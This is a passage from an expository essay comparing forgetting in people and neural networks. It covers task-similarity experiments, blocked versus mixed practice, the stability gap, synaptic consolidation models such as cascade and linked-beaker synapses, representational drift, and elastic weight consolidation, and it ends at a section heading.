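In the word-list comparison, people forgot gradually and a network lost everything, but the comparison was uneven because the people already knew a language. Recent experiments are fairer because they give people and networks the same unfamiliar task in the same order. People forgot more in these experiments than the older comparison suggested, but people and networks sometimes responded to the same training in opposite ways.

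### Plants on a planet

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) asked 305 volunteers to learn where imaginary plants grow on a circular planet. Each of six plants had one location in summer and another in winter. For each plant, volunteers marked the summer location on a dial and saw the right answer, then did the same for winter. A hidden rule connected the two locations. For example, every plant's winter location might be 120° clockwise from its summer one. Volunteers had to memorise each summer location separately, but anyone who discovered the rule could work out the winter one.

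Six new plants then appeared without warning. For one group the rule stayed the same, for a "near" group it shifted by 30°, and for a "far" group it shifted by 180°. Finally the first six plants came back. This time the volunteers got feedback only on the summer locations, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using. Each volunteer also had a matching two-layer linear network, trained on the same plants in the same order.

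The networks in the near group adapted quickly to the new plants, but then applied the new rule to the old plants and showed no trace of the original rule. Those in the far group learned the second task slowly and returned to the first rule without trouble. People showed the same pattern more weakly. People in the near group did better than those in the far group when the new plants appeared, but were afterwards about 20 percentage points more likely to use the wrong rule (95% confidence interval 8 to 31).

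The more similar task did more damage. Each plant had its own input unit, so the inputs never overlapped and only overlap between the hidden patterns could cause interference. The correct answers explain when that overlap arose. Suppose a plant's summer location has the coordinates (1, 0) and the first rule is 90°, which puts its winter location at (0, 1). The network's four outputs should then be (1, 0, 0, 1). The table shows the correct outputs for another plant with the same summer location under each of the other rules.

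| Rule for the new plant | Correct outputs | Dot product with (1, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same (90°) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Near (120°) | (1, 0, −0.5, 0.87) | 1.87 |
| Far (270°) | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 0 |

Under the near rule, a network can reuse its hidden patterns and adjust the output weights a little, which spoils its answers for the old plants. Under the far rule, the old patterns are useless, so the network has to build new ones. Holton and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the angle between the sets of hidden patterns for the two tasks. It was 0° (complete overlap) in the near group and 90° (no overlap) in the far group.

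A 180° shift is a special case because it makes the dot product exactly zero. A 90° shift would give a dot product of 1, and the experiment tested no shifts between 30° and 180°. Tasks can also be similar in one way and different in another. The word lists, for example, had similar inputs but dissimilar answers. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* shows mathematically, for a simple linear model, that this combination is the worst for both transfer and memory.

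The human result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Holton and colleagues excluded volunteers who never adopted the second rule, as they had announced in advance. This removed 21 of the 101 people in the near group but only 7 of the 101 in the far group. Those people had presumably kept the first rule, so counting them would narrow the difference between the groups. Second, the volunteers who used the new rule on the old plants may not have forgotten the first rule. Nobody had told them there were two tasks, and they might reasonably have taken a 30° shift for a correction. Asking them to state both rules would have helped settle this.

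### Lumpers and splitters

Some people in the near group forgot more than others. Of the 80 whom Holton and colleagues analysed, 38 mostly used the second rule on the old plants and 42 went back to the first. The researchers called the 38 "lumpers" and the 42 "splitters", after Darwin's terms for naturalists who merge species and those who divide them.

The splitters had better memory, but they had more trouble when the new plants appeared. They were also worse at using the rule to infer a winter location they had never seen for a plant in the first task. However, they were better at memorising the summer locations, which suggests that the lumpers weren't simply trying harder.

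Holton and colleagues imitated both groups by changing the size of a network's random starting weights. With small weights, the network does what researchers call "rich" learning, in which training shapes the hidden patterns around the structure of the task. With large weights, it does "lazy" learning, in which the hidden patterns stay close to their random starting values, which already differ from item to item, and the network learns mostly by adjusting its output weights. In the table, an accuracy of 1 is a perfect answer and 0.5 is the result of random guessing.

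| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the new plants appeared | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on the winter location they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At the end of the study, the volunteers also had to say whether each plant had first appeared early on or halfway through. Splitters were right 90% of the time and lumpers 76%, as one might expect if lumpers had merged the two tasks.

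The match is impressive for such a simple model, but the size of the model's starting weights has no known equivalent in the brain. The results also don't show that anyone is a lumper by temperament, since each person did only one task. Holton and colleagues also simulated replay, protection of important weights and separate modules, and none of these resembled the splitters as closely as lazy learning did. That isn't evidence against such mechanisms in the brain, because the whole study took about 35 minutes and some of the mechanisms may need hours or a night's sleep.

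### When practice in blocks works better

*Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same Oxford laboratory, reported a sharp difference between people and networks. Volunteers decided which trees to plant in each of two gardens. In one garden, leafy trees grew well for some volunteers and badly for others. In the other, growth depended on the number of branches. The volunteers had to learn these rules from how each tree grew.

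Everyone practised on 200 trees per garden. One group did all 200 for one garden before starting on the other, while another got the gardens in random order. A third group switched gardens every 20 trees, and a fourth every two. All then took the same test, with new trees, the gardens in random order and no feedback. Those who had switched only once did best, even though the test should have favoured those who had practised in random order. They beat the random-order group by about half a standard deviation, and did better even on trials where the garden had just changed.

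Image networks did the reverse. With mixed practice, they quickly learned the rules for both gardens almost perfectly. With blocked practice, their performance on the first garden fell to chance after they learned the second, even though every picture showed the garden, which indicated which rule applied.

Replay in the hippocampus could explain why people didn't forget the first garden, but it can't easily explain why blocked practice was better than mixed practice, since replay helps by imitating mixed practice. Flesch and colleagues analysed the volunteers' mistakes to find out why. After blocked practice, people tended to judge trees by their leaves in one garden and by their branches in the other. After mixed practice, they were more likely to use a single compromise rule in both, favouring trees that scored well on leaves and branches combined. A model in which people knew both rules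 but sometimes confused them didn't fit the data.

Prior knowledge mattered too. In a second experiment, volunteers first arranged pictures of the trees by similarity. Those who already sorted them by leaves and branches gained more from blocked practice. To give a network similar knowledge, Flesch and colleagues first trained another network to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees, without any gardens, and used the features it had learned. This reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

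Blocked practice may also make it easier to attend to one feature at a time. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the signal for a task fades gradually after the task changes instead of switching off. Suppose that on each trial the signal moves halfway from its old value to the current task. In a long block, it comes to represent the current task almost exclusively. If the tasks alternate, it settles at two-thirds current task and one-third the other, so some of what is learned about one garden carries over to the other. The model also learns which units to use for each task, which protects what it learned in the first block during the second.

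Flesch and colleagues cite studies in which mixed practice worked better than blocked practice for badminton serves, translation and mathematics. When they changed their task so that growth depended on a combination of leaves and branches that is hard to put into words, the blocked and mixed groups scored about equally. People who practiced in blocks still learned more accurate rules but made more random errors.

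People may learn in two ways: by working out a simple rule from the last few examples, which is easier if those examples all follow the same rule, and by making many small changes slowly. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* partly supports this idea. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed practice whether or not the task had a simple rule. So the advantage people get from practicing in blocks probably doesn't come from slow weight changes alone.

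The effect of practice order also depends on how similar the tasks are. Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, found that mixing two tasks hindered people more when the tasks had similar structures. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people who read 200 short stories learned to predict them better when the stories were grouped into blocks by which of two hidden patterns they followed. Networks without a way to separate the two patterns needed the stories to be mixed.

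### Reaching movements and rats' clocks

People do show severe interference when they learn movements. Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Todorov (1994), in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, found that learning a second movement skill can disrupt the first. This happens if the person learns the second skill straight away, but there is little disruption if hours pass in between. Brashers-Krug and colleagues concluded that motor memories consolidate, and they reproduced their results with a network made of separate modules whose connections changed at different speeds.

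The delay can't protect the networks described so far, because their weights don't change between lessons. Its protective effect in people suggests that the brain keeps processing the memory after practice ends. Mixed practice may also protect a movement skill. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* suggests that short, alternating sessions produce more stable memories than long blocks, and cites an experiment by Osu and colleagues in which people adapted to two opposing forces on the hand.

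The closest animal parallel to catastrophic forgetting comes from experiments in the 1990s on rats' sense of time. Rats learned that pressing a lever would bring food 40 seconds after a trial began, and came to press fastest at about that time. The experimenters then changed the interval to 8 seconds, and later back to 40. The rats took as long to readjust to 40 seconds as they had to adjust to 8, so their earlier training apparently saved them no time.

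Other rats learned both intervals together, with food coming sometimes after 8 seconds and sometimes after 40. The experimenters then used only the 40-second interval until the rats no longer expected food at 8 seconds. When the interval changed to 8 seconds and later back to 40, these rats adjusted quickly both times.

We would expect this of a simple network. Rats have a hippocampus and a neocortex, so having two learning systems evidently doesn't prevent every such loss. But there are other explanations. The rats that learned both intervals had also learned that the interval could vary, which may have made them quicker to notice a change. For the other rats, the 40-second interval no longer applied, so it made sense to drop it.

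### A dip that the usual tests miss

All these experiments test memory of the first task only after the second has been learned. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update and discovered the stability gap, the temporary drop in performance on old tasks mentioned earlier. It appeared even in networks that used replay.

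In one experiment, networks learned three tasks in turn, each with the same handwritten digits rotated by a further fixed angle. The lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 94% with rotations of 10° and 69% with rotations of 80°. Average accuracy at the end, the usual measure, differed by only 6.6 percentage points.

Here the gap grew as the tasks became less similar, whereas Holton and colleagues found more interference between similar tasks. The results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Holton and colleagues' plant tasks used separate inputs, and only the rule changed. Pictures of digits share many pixels, so after a large rotation, overlapping inputs require different answers.

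De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the corrections that old and new examples produce. When a new task begins, the network makes almost no error on the replayed examples, so the new examples determine the first updates. The replayed examples start to counteract these updates only after performance on the old task has dropped. Replay therefore works partly by making the network relearn what it has just lost.

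Replaying more old data doesn't solve the problem. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, gave an image network all the old data at every stage, and the stability gap remained. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), other researchers have found the gap in language models that continue training on new text, and even when the old and new data come from the same distribution.

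The two-weight unit shows how this can happen. Its weights start at (1, 1), which solves task A, and must reach (0, 2), which solves both A and B. Suppose each step reduces the errors on A and B together, with a learning rate of 0.0001.

| Steps | Answer to A (correct: 2) | Answer to B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 1.83 | 0.80 |
| 8,600 | 1.73 | 0.55 |
| 20,000 | 1.79 | 0.34 |
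| 50,000 | 1.93 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.99 | 0.02 |

None of this loss is necessary. If the second weight rose by as much as the first fell, their sum would stay at 2 and A would stay right throughout. But gradient descent doesn't raise the second weight at the start, because that weight doesn't affect B and A has no error yet. The second weight rises only after the fall in the first has made the answer to A wrong.

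One method, gradient projection, could avoid the dip by removing from each update the part that would increase the error on old tasks. This works almost perfectly in the two-weight unit. After one tiny step has disturbed A, the next step lowers one weight and raises the other by the same amount, which is the straight path. Hess and colleagues tried the method in deep networks with replay, but found no clear and consistent benefit.

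Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the finding to networks that learn from rewards. Their networks learned to balance a pole on a cart in a simulation. The physics was the same in all three tasks, but the program scrambled the four numbers describing the cart and pole differently in each. The networks kept practising every earlier task equally, and an extra input identified the task. With each of the four learning algorithms, performance on an old task still dropped sharply after at least one switch between tasks.

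Pusch and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lie on a straight line between the weights before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, these networks did nearly as well on the first task as those at either end, so the dip during training was avoidable. For the other two, performance also fell along the line. A path that avoids the dip may still exist for them, but it would have to be curved.

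### Do people have a stability gap?

De Lange and colleagues ended by asking whether the brain also temporarily forgets when it learns something new. Researchers at Groningen and KU Leuven took up the question in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) illustrates it with a student who knows French and keeps taking French lessons after starting Spanish. A network in that position would get worse at French for a while, despite the lessons. The researchers searched the scientific literature for signs that this happens to people too, and hope the comparison will reveal something about how the brain learns.

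The studies described above can't answer the question. Holton's volunteers didn't practise the first task while they learned the second, so any forgetting could be ordinary interference. Flesch's mixed-practice group learned both tasks from the start, so it had no well-learned task to forget.

In his 2026 talk, van de Ven proposed a direct test. People would first learn one task well, then practise it together with a second task while the experimenter kept testing them on the first. A stability gap would appear as a drop in performance on the first task, followed by a recovery. A University of Groningen project on temporary forgetting in networks and people is due to run until 2029.

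Such a test would have to be sensitive. In networks the drop can come within the first few updates, so the experimenter would need to test people almost as soon as they began the second task, and average the results over many people. A graded response, such as a position on a dial, would be better than a right-or-wrong score, which could miss a small shift like the one from 2 to 1.73.

The experimenter would also have to rule out other causes. People often do worse just after switching tasks because their attention is slow to shift, even if their memory is intact. They also have temporary lapses in memory after training, as Northwestern University's *Forgetting may be a crucial step to remembering later* (2024) describes. One control group could continue with the first task alone, and another could switch between that task and one it already knew. If performance dropped and then recovered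 only in the people learning something new, that would be good evidence of a stability gap.

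## How can a synapse be both changeable and lasting?

The brain continues to work on a memory after practice ends, partly inside individual synapses. A synapse is a small chemical system in which an increase in strength can fade within hours or last for months, whereas a weight in an artificial network is a single number that every update replaces.

### Potentiation, tags and proteins

In 1973 Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of high-frequency electrical stimulation strengthened synapses in the rabbit hippocampus for a long time. Neuroscientists call this effect long-term potentiation, and they call lasting weakening long-term depression. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) reviews the evidence linking potentiation to learning. Learning that depends on the hippocampus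 strengthens synapses there, and electrical stimulation can then strengthen them less. Heavy stimulation before training, which may use up the synapses that can still change, made animals worse at learning new places but spared well-established memories. A drug that blocks potentiation in the hippocampus also kept animals from learning places.

*Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017) describes an early and a late phase of potentiation. In the early phase, calcium enters the synapse and activates molecules that are already there. One of them is the enzyme CaMKII, and a typical synapse holds 5 to 30 fixed copies. Each copy works as a switch, but the cell replaces it after about 30 hours. Francis Crick suggested in 1984 how a group of molecules could keep its state while its members are replaced. If most copies are active, they activate each new one, and if most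 are inactive, the new one stays inactive.

In the late phase, the cell switches on genes and makes new proteins, which can change the synapse's shape and make the potentiation last. But a cell has thousands of synapses, and only some of them should become permanently stronger. The synaptic tagging and capture hypothesis explains how the proteins could affect the right ones:

1. Activity strengthens a synapse and leaves a temporary chemical tag there.
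2. A strong enough event makes the cell produce the proteins and distribute them.
3. Tagged synapses capture the proteins.
4. The proteins stabilise those synapses at their new strength.

A tagged synapse that captures no proteins drifts back to its old strength. So a synapse can change at once, but later events determine whether the change lasts. A trivial experience might leave a permanent trace if something important happens soon afterwards.

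*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) describes a simulation of this kind of consolidation. A network of nerve cells received three stimuli repeatedly for 2,400 seconds. With consolidation, it formed a separate group of cells for each stimulus, and each group kept firing after its stimulus ended. Without consolidation, only one group stayed active, whatever the stimulus. The cells in a group often fired together when no stimulus was present, which slowly weakened the synapses that carried the stimulus.

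### Watching spines, and shrinking them

Most excitatory synapses in the neocortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on the receiving cell. A larger spine generally means a stronger synapse, so researchers can follow changes in synapses under a microscope.

Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, tracked dendritic spines through the skulls of living mice. The mice learned to stay on a rotating rod that kept speeding up. Two days of training produced extra new spines in the motor cortex, about 5–7% of the total. Mice that ran a similar distance on a slow rod grew no extra spines. Two more days of the same training did not increase spine formation further, but training the mice to run backwards did.

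More than three-quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks. The number that survived until day 7 correlated closely with how well a mouse performed that day (r = 0.93), while the total number of new spines didn't (r = −0.13). The loss of old spines correlated with performance just as closely (r = 0.94), so learning seems to involve removing connections as well as adding them.

Yang and colleagues estimated that 0.8% of the spines formed each day last for 73 to 80 months on average, about twice a mouse's lifespan. By this long extrapolation, two days of learning would leave about two million new spines in the cortex for life. When they checked directly, 2 of 42 new spines in the motor cortex were still there after three months, as were 2 of 50 after five months in the cortex that serves the whiskers.

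Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, tested whether the spines hold the skill, which a correlation can't show. They used an engineered protein that collects in newly formed or recently enlarged spines and shrinks them under blue light. After mice learned to stay on the rotating rod, the researchers shone the light on their motor cortex. The mice lost much of their improvement, and the loss was greatest in those that had learned the most. Shrinking spines that had grown in the same area during a different movement task left the skill intact.

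Hoshiba and colleagues report that mice that trained on the rod again after the light strengthened many of the same spines, while mice that instead learned to walk along a beam mostly strengthened different ones. The two tasks shared more cells than synapses, so two memories can use many of the same units and still depend partly on different weights.

The light disrupted the skill when applied right after training or a day later, but not two days later, according to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*. By then the skill may no longer have depended on those spines alone, or the protein may have disappeared from them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a new skill needs its enlarged spines, but weak evidence about a skill learned months ago. It is also unusual because, according to *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes*, most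 evidence that spines grow with potentiation comes from brain slices and isolated cells, and few cases of growth after learning have been documented in living animals.

Ryan and colleagues trained mice to fear a box, then gave them a drug that blocked the making of new proteins, which also prevented lasting potentiation. The mice later showed no fear of the box. But when the researchers used light to activate the cells that had been active during training, the fear returned. Potentiation may therefore matter most for letting an ordinary cue activate the right cells. The interrupted-replay experiment in rats, described earlier, also suggested this, since the lost memory seemed intact but hard to retrieve.

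### Why a simple switch forgets so fast

Crick's idea explains how a synapse could keep its state while its molecules are replaced, but not how it could keep that state when storing the next memory requires a different one.

Daniel Amit's group discovered the problem in the early 1990s, when they tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store almost nothing. Theorists had missed this because their models from the 1980s let weights grow without limit. If each memory adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from every one of $N$ weights, a memory's trace never shrinks, but the noise from later memories grows. After $t$ later memories, the ratio of trace to noise is $\sqrt{N/t}$, which stays above 1 until $t$ reaches $N$. Real synapses have limits, and Fusi cites an estimate that a synapse can have at most 26 distinguishable strengths.

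The simplest limited synapse has two states, strong (+1) and weak (−1). Let a memory be a random pattern that assigns one of these values to each of $N$ synapses, and let each synapse adopt its assigned value with probability $q$. We measure the trace by multiplying each synapse's actual value by its assigned value and adding up the results.

- **Signal.** About $qN$ synapses adopt their assigned values, and the rest match or mismatch by chance, so the sum averages $qN$. Each later memory resets a random fraction $q$ of the synapses. After $t$ later memories, the signal is $qN(1-q)^t$.
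- **Noise.** Other memories make the sum fluctuate by about $\sqrt{N}$, as the number of heads minus tails does in $N$ coin tosses.

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \approx q\sqrt{N}\,(1-q)^t$$

If a memory counts as lost when the ratio falls to 1, its lifetime is

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{q}$$

The initial ratio measures plasticity and the lifetime measures stability. A high initial ratio also lets the system recall a memory from a poor or partial cue.

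| Chance of change, $q$ | Initial ratio, 1 million synapses | Lifetime in memories, 1 million synapses | Lifetime in memories, 100 million synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 229 | 458 |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | 367 | 1,219 |

Making the synapses ten times less plastic, by lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01, makes a memory last about five times as long but leaves it ten times fainter at the start. The last row shows the value of $q$ that gives the longest lifetime for a million synapses, but the system still holds only 367 memories, all of them faint. Adding synapses doesn't help much either. At $q = 0.1$, a hundredfold increase adds only 22 memories, because the lifetime grows with the logarithm of $N$. Giving each synapse $m$ strengths instead of two multiplies the lifetime by at most about $m^2$, and the lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

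The calculation is also optimistic in assuming an ideal observer who can read every synapse and knows which pattern to look for, which no brain circuit can do. On the other hand, it assumes that each memory involves all the synapses. If only 1% of cells are active in a memory, and only synapses between two active cells change, the memory affects just one synapse in 10,000. Sparse patterns, like those in the hippocampus, can therefore make memories last much longer, but each memory then holds less information.

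A network can benefit from overwriting some of its old memories. The Hopfield network, a classic model of memory from 1982, has no limits on its weights. Zenke and Laborieux describe how it suddenly becomes unable to recall any of its memories, old or new, when it reaches its capacity. Limits on the weights prevent this by letting old memories fade to make room for new ones.

### A synapse with hidden depths

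*Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (Fusi, Drew and Abbott, 2005) proposed that a synapse could be changeable at some times and resistant at others. In the cascade model, a synapse is either strong or weak, but each strength has several levels, and the synapse flips less easily at deeper levels. When a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, its strength stays the same, but it may move one level deeper. If each level halves the chance of flipping, a synapse at the fifth level is 16 times less likely to flip than one at the first.

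In the cascade model, a synapse's history affects how easily it can change, which is a form of metaplasticity. At any moment, some synapses are at the top of the cascade, where they change easily and can record a new memory strongly, while others are deeper, where they resist change and preserve old memories. The easily changed synapses lose their part of a memory trace quickly and the resistant ones lose theirs slowly, so the whole trace decays roughly as $1/t$ instead of exponentially.

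With a million synapses, a ratio that starts at 1,000 and decays as $1/t$ falls to 1 after about 1,000 memories. (This ignores constants and logarithmic factors, which lower the real figures.) The lifetime now grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, the same rate as the initial ratio. However, Fusi notes that a mixture of simple two-state synapses, some fast and some slow, follows the same laws. The cascade performs significantly better than such a mixture at any size, but its advantage doesn't grow with the number of synapses.

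### Linked beakers

A model published in 2016 does much better. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, an earlier version of that work, explain it with a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse. Pouring liquid in strengthens the synapse, and removing liquid weakens it. The other beakers stand for hidden chemical processes that don't affect the strength directly. Liquid flows between neighbours until their levels match:

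$$C_k\frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1,k}(u_{k-1}-u_k) + g_{k,k+1}(u_{k+1}-u_k)$$

Here $u_k$ is the level in beaker $k$ relative to its resting level, $C_k$ is the beaker's area, and the $g$ values are the widths of the tubes.

If all the beakers and tubes are the same size, added liquid spreads along the row as heat spreads along a metal rod. After a time $t$, it has reached about $\sqrt{t}$ beakers, so the extra level in the first beaker has fallen to about $1/\sqrt{t}$ of its initial value. A trace that starts at 1,000 and decays this way reaches 1 after a million memories.

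That arrangement would need an implausible number of beakers, so Benna and Fusi merged them. The first stays as it is, the next two become one, the next four become one, and so on, which turns 31 beakers into five. Merging alone speeds up the decay to $1/t$, because liquid now crosses a large beaker in one step. Making each tube half as wide as the one before restores the slower decay. Each extra beaker then quadruples the longest time the synapse can hold a trace. With ten beakers and one new memory a minute, that time is about four years.

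Liquid flows in both directions, so when a new memory briefly raises or lowers the level in the first beaker, the beakers behind it bring that level back towards its older value. The slow processes can therefore restore an old memory's effect on the synapse after a new one has disturbed it.

| Type of synapse | Decay of the trace | Initial ratio grows as | Lifetime grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, fast | exponential | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\log N$ |
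| Two states, slow | exponential | no growth | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Cascade | $1/t$ | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ |
| Linked beakers | $1/\sqrt{t}$ | $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ | $N/\log N$ |

A trace can't usefully decay much more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. The spread of a weight's values depends on what remains of each past change after decay, squared and added together. With $1/\sqrt{t}$ decay, a million past changes of size 1 add up to a variance of only about 14. With $1/t^{1/4}$ decay, the variance would be about 2,000, and the weight would soon hit its limits.

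The model works even with large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, and its slowest process needs only two levels, as in Crick's switch. It is much more sensitive to an imbalance between strengthening and weakening. It also assumes that memories are random and unrelated to each other. Real experiences are neither, but Benna and Fusi argue that a brain could first remove whatever a new memory shares with old ones and store only the rest.

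### Do real synapses have hidden states?

Experimenters have found many forms of metaplasticity. For example, synapses become harder to weaken after a long series of strengthening events. The beaker model reproduces this. In one simulation, two synapses had about the same strength, but one had been strengthened five times and the other 50 times. When both were weakened, the change lasted in the first but soon wore off in the second, because the second had more liquid in its hidden beakers.

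This shows that strength alone doesn't determine how a synapse will respond, but not that the hidden part exists to protect memories. In an influential 1982 theory by Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, metaplasticity keeps cells from becoming overactive. When a cell has been firing a lot, its threshold for strengthening rises, which makes it harder to excite further. According to Zenke and Laborieux, experimenters found some evidence of this moving threshold, but also many changes confined to particular synapses.

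Tagging is further evidence, because a tagged synapse and an untagged one can have the same strength and still respond differently when the proteins arrive. Fusi reports that models need at least three variables per synapse to match the tagging experiments. Real synapses have enough kinds of protein that they could have many more variables, since biologists have identified over 1,000 proteins on the receiving side, fewer than a tenth of them receptors. But a row of three beakers, with the sizes given above, would hold a trace for only about 128 memories, so the known variables fall well short of what the theory requires.

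The fast and slow variables might be in different synapses. Fusi suggests that the fastest could be in the hippocampus and the slowest in the cortex, with replay transferring changes between them. The same mathematics would then describe both synaptic and systems consolidation.

Human forgetting tends to follow a power law, but the exponent varies a lot between experiments, partly because people rehearse what they have learned. Benna and Fusi therefore proposed a test on single synapses. An experimenter would strengthen and weaken a synapse about 1,000 times in random order and measure how closely its strength correlates with its strength at earlier times. In their model, this correlation falls in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the delay, while models with faster decay produce a steep curve. The test is hard because the strengthening and weakening must balance,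 and checking the balance could take as long as the experiment.

### Does a lasting memory need lasting synapses?

Yang's experiments with mice suggest that a memory can last without all of the dendritic spines that were present when it formed. Mice that trained on a rotating rod for a week at one month of age still did better than untrained mice at four months. By then, about 30% of the spines they had at one month were gone.

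The signal-to-noise formula shows why a memory could survive this. Losing 30% of the synapses at random multiplies $\sqrt{N}$ by 0.84, so a ratio of 100 falls only to 84. The lost spines may also have had nothing to do with the skill, since nobody knew which ones it used. The puzzle is greater in the hippocampus, where spines are less stable. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* describes the factors that determine their lifespan as only partly understood.

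Different cells can gradually come to respond to the same familiar thing, even while an animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists have recorded this shift, called representational drift, in several species, brain areas and senses.

Braun and colleagues showed how this can happen by randomly varying the weights of their two-layer linear networks among settings that give the same outputs. A separate decoder, trained at the start to read the hidden units, soon stopped working, even though the networks' outputs never changed. The same thing happens in the smallest possible network, which has one input, one hidden unit and one output.

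| First weight | Second weight | Output for an input of 1 | Output of a fixed decoder with weight 3 | Error from random noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 16.25 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 4.2 | 4 |

Drift is therefore harmless only if everything that receives signals from the drifting cells adjusts with them. In a brain, one group of cells sends signals to many others, so a stable memory might require continual small changes elsewhere in the brain.

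The last column gives the average squared error when small random noise disturbs both weights, in multiples of the noise's variance. This error equals the sum of the squared weights and is smallest when the two are equal. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that the networks that best withstand noise in their weights can still rotate or reflect their hidden patterns, but cannot change the similarities between those patterns. Synapses are noisy, so if brains have adapted to that noise, they may be less free to drift than the mathematics allows.

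Nonlinear networks can also change their hidden activity a lot and still give the same answers. In one demonstration, researchers rearranged the hidden activity of a network that classified handwritten digits until the patterns for 1,024 pictures together formed an image of two elephants. The network still gave every training picture the same label as before.

Braun and colleagues conclude that the stability-plasticity dilemma need not apply to a whole network, even if it applies to single synapses. This fits with the experiment in which blue light erased a skill. The light shrank one set of spines without any compensating change elsewhere, whereas the weight changes in a drifting network cancel each other out.

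But their analysis covers which weight settings solve a task and doesn't explain how a network would find one that also solves the next task. In the two-weight example, (0, 2) solved both tasks, yet training on B alone stopped at (0, 1). Having many solutions makes it more likely that one of them suits both old and new tasks. To reach it, the network still needs replayed examples, a record of which weights matter most, or some other way to avoid changes that harm the old task.

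## Does protecting the important weights of a network work?

A training program can identify which weights an old task depends on and hold them near their old values while the network learns something else, instead of replaying the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They were partly inspired by the experiments in which shrinking a mouse's enlarged spines erased a skill.

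When the network has finished learning task A, the program saves the value of every weight and estimates how important each one is. While the network learns task B, the program adds a penalty to the error:

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary error on B, $w_i^*$ is the saved value of a weight, $F_i$ is its importance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. Large networks have many settings of their weights that solve the same task, so there is a good chance that one of the solutions to B lies close to the network's solution to A.

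Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the penalty as blending old and current weights at every step. In gradient descent, it moves each weight a fraction $\eta\lambda F_i$ of the way back to its saved value. If that fraction exceeds 2, the weight lands further from the saved value than it started, and training breaks down.

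### Where the penalty comes from

From a Bayesian point of view, training is a search for the weights that are most probable given the data. For two tasks with data $D_A$ and $D_B$,

$$\log p(w \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the error on B with its sign reversed. The second term contains all the information the examples of A give about the weights, so a learner that had it could discard those examples. Nobody can compute this term exactly for a large network, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the saved weights. David MacKay had applied this approach to neural networks in 1992. The penalty contains squares because the logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic function.

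The bell curve is narrow for weights that A pins down and wide for weights that hardly affect it. EWC estimates the width from the Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The average runs over A's inputs $x$ and over answers $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. A high value means a small change in the weight would change the predictions a lot. The program can compute the Fisher information from first derivatives alone, and if the network fits the task well, the result is close to the curvature of the error.

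The full Fisher information is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. One of Kirkpatrick's digit networks, with two hidden layers of 400 units, had about 480,000 weights, so its table would have about 230 billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

### What the diagonal leaves out

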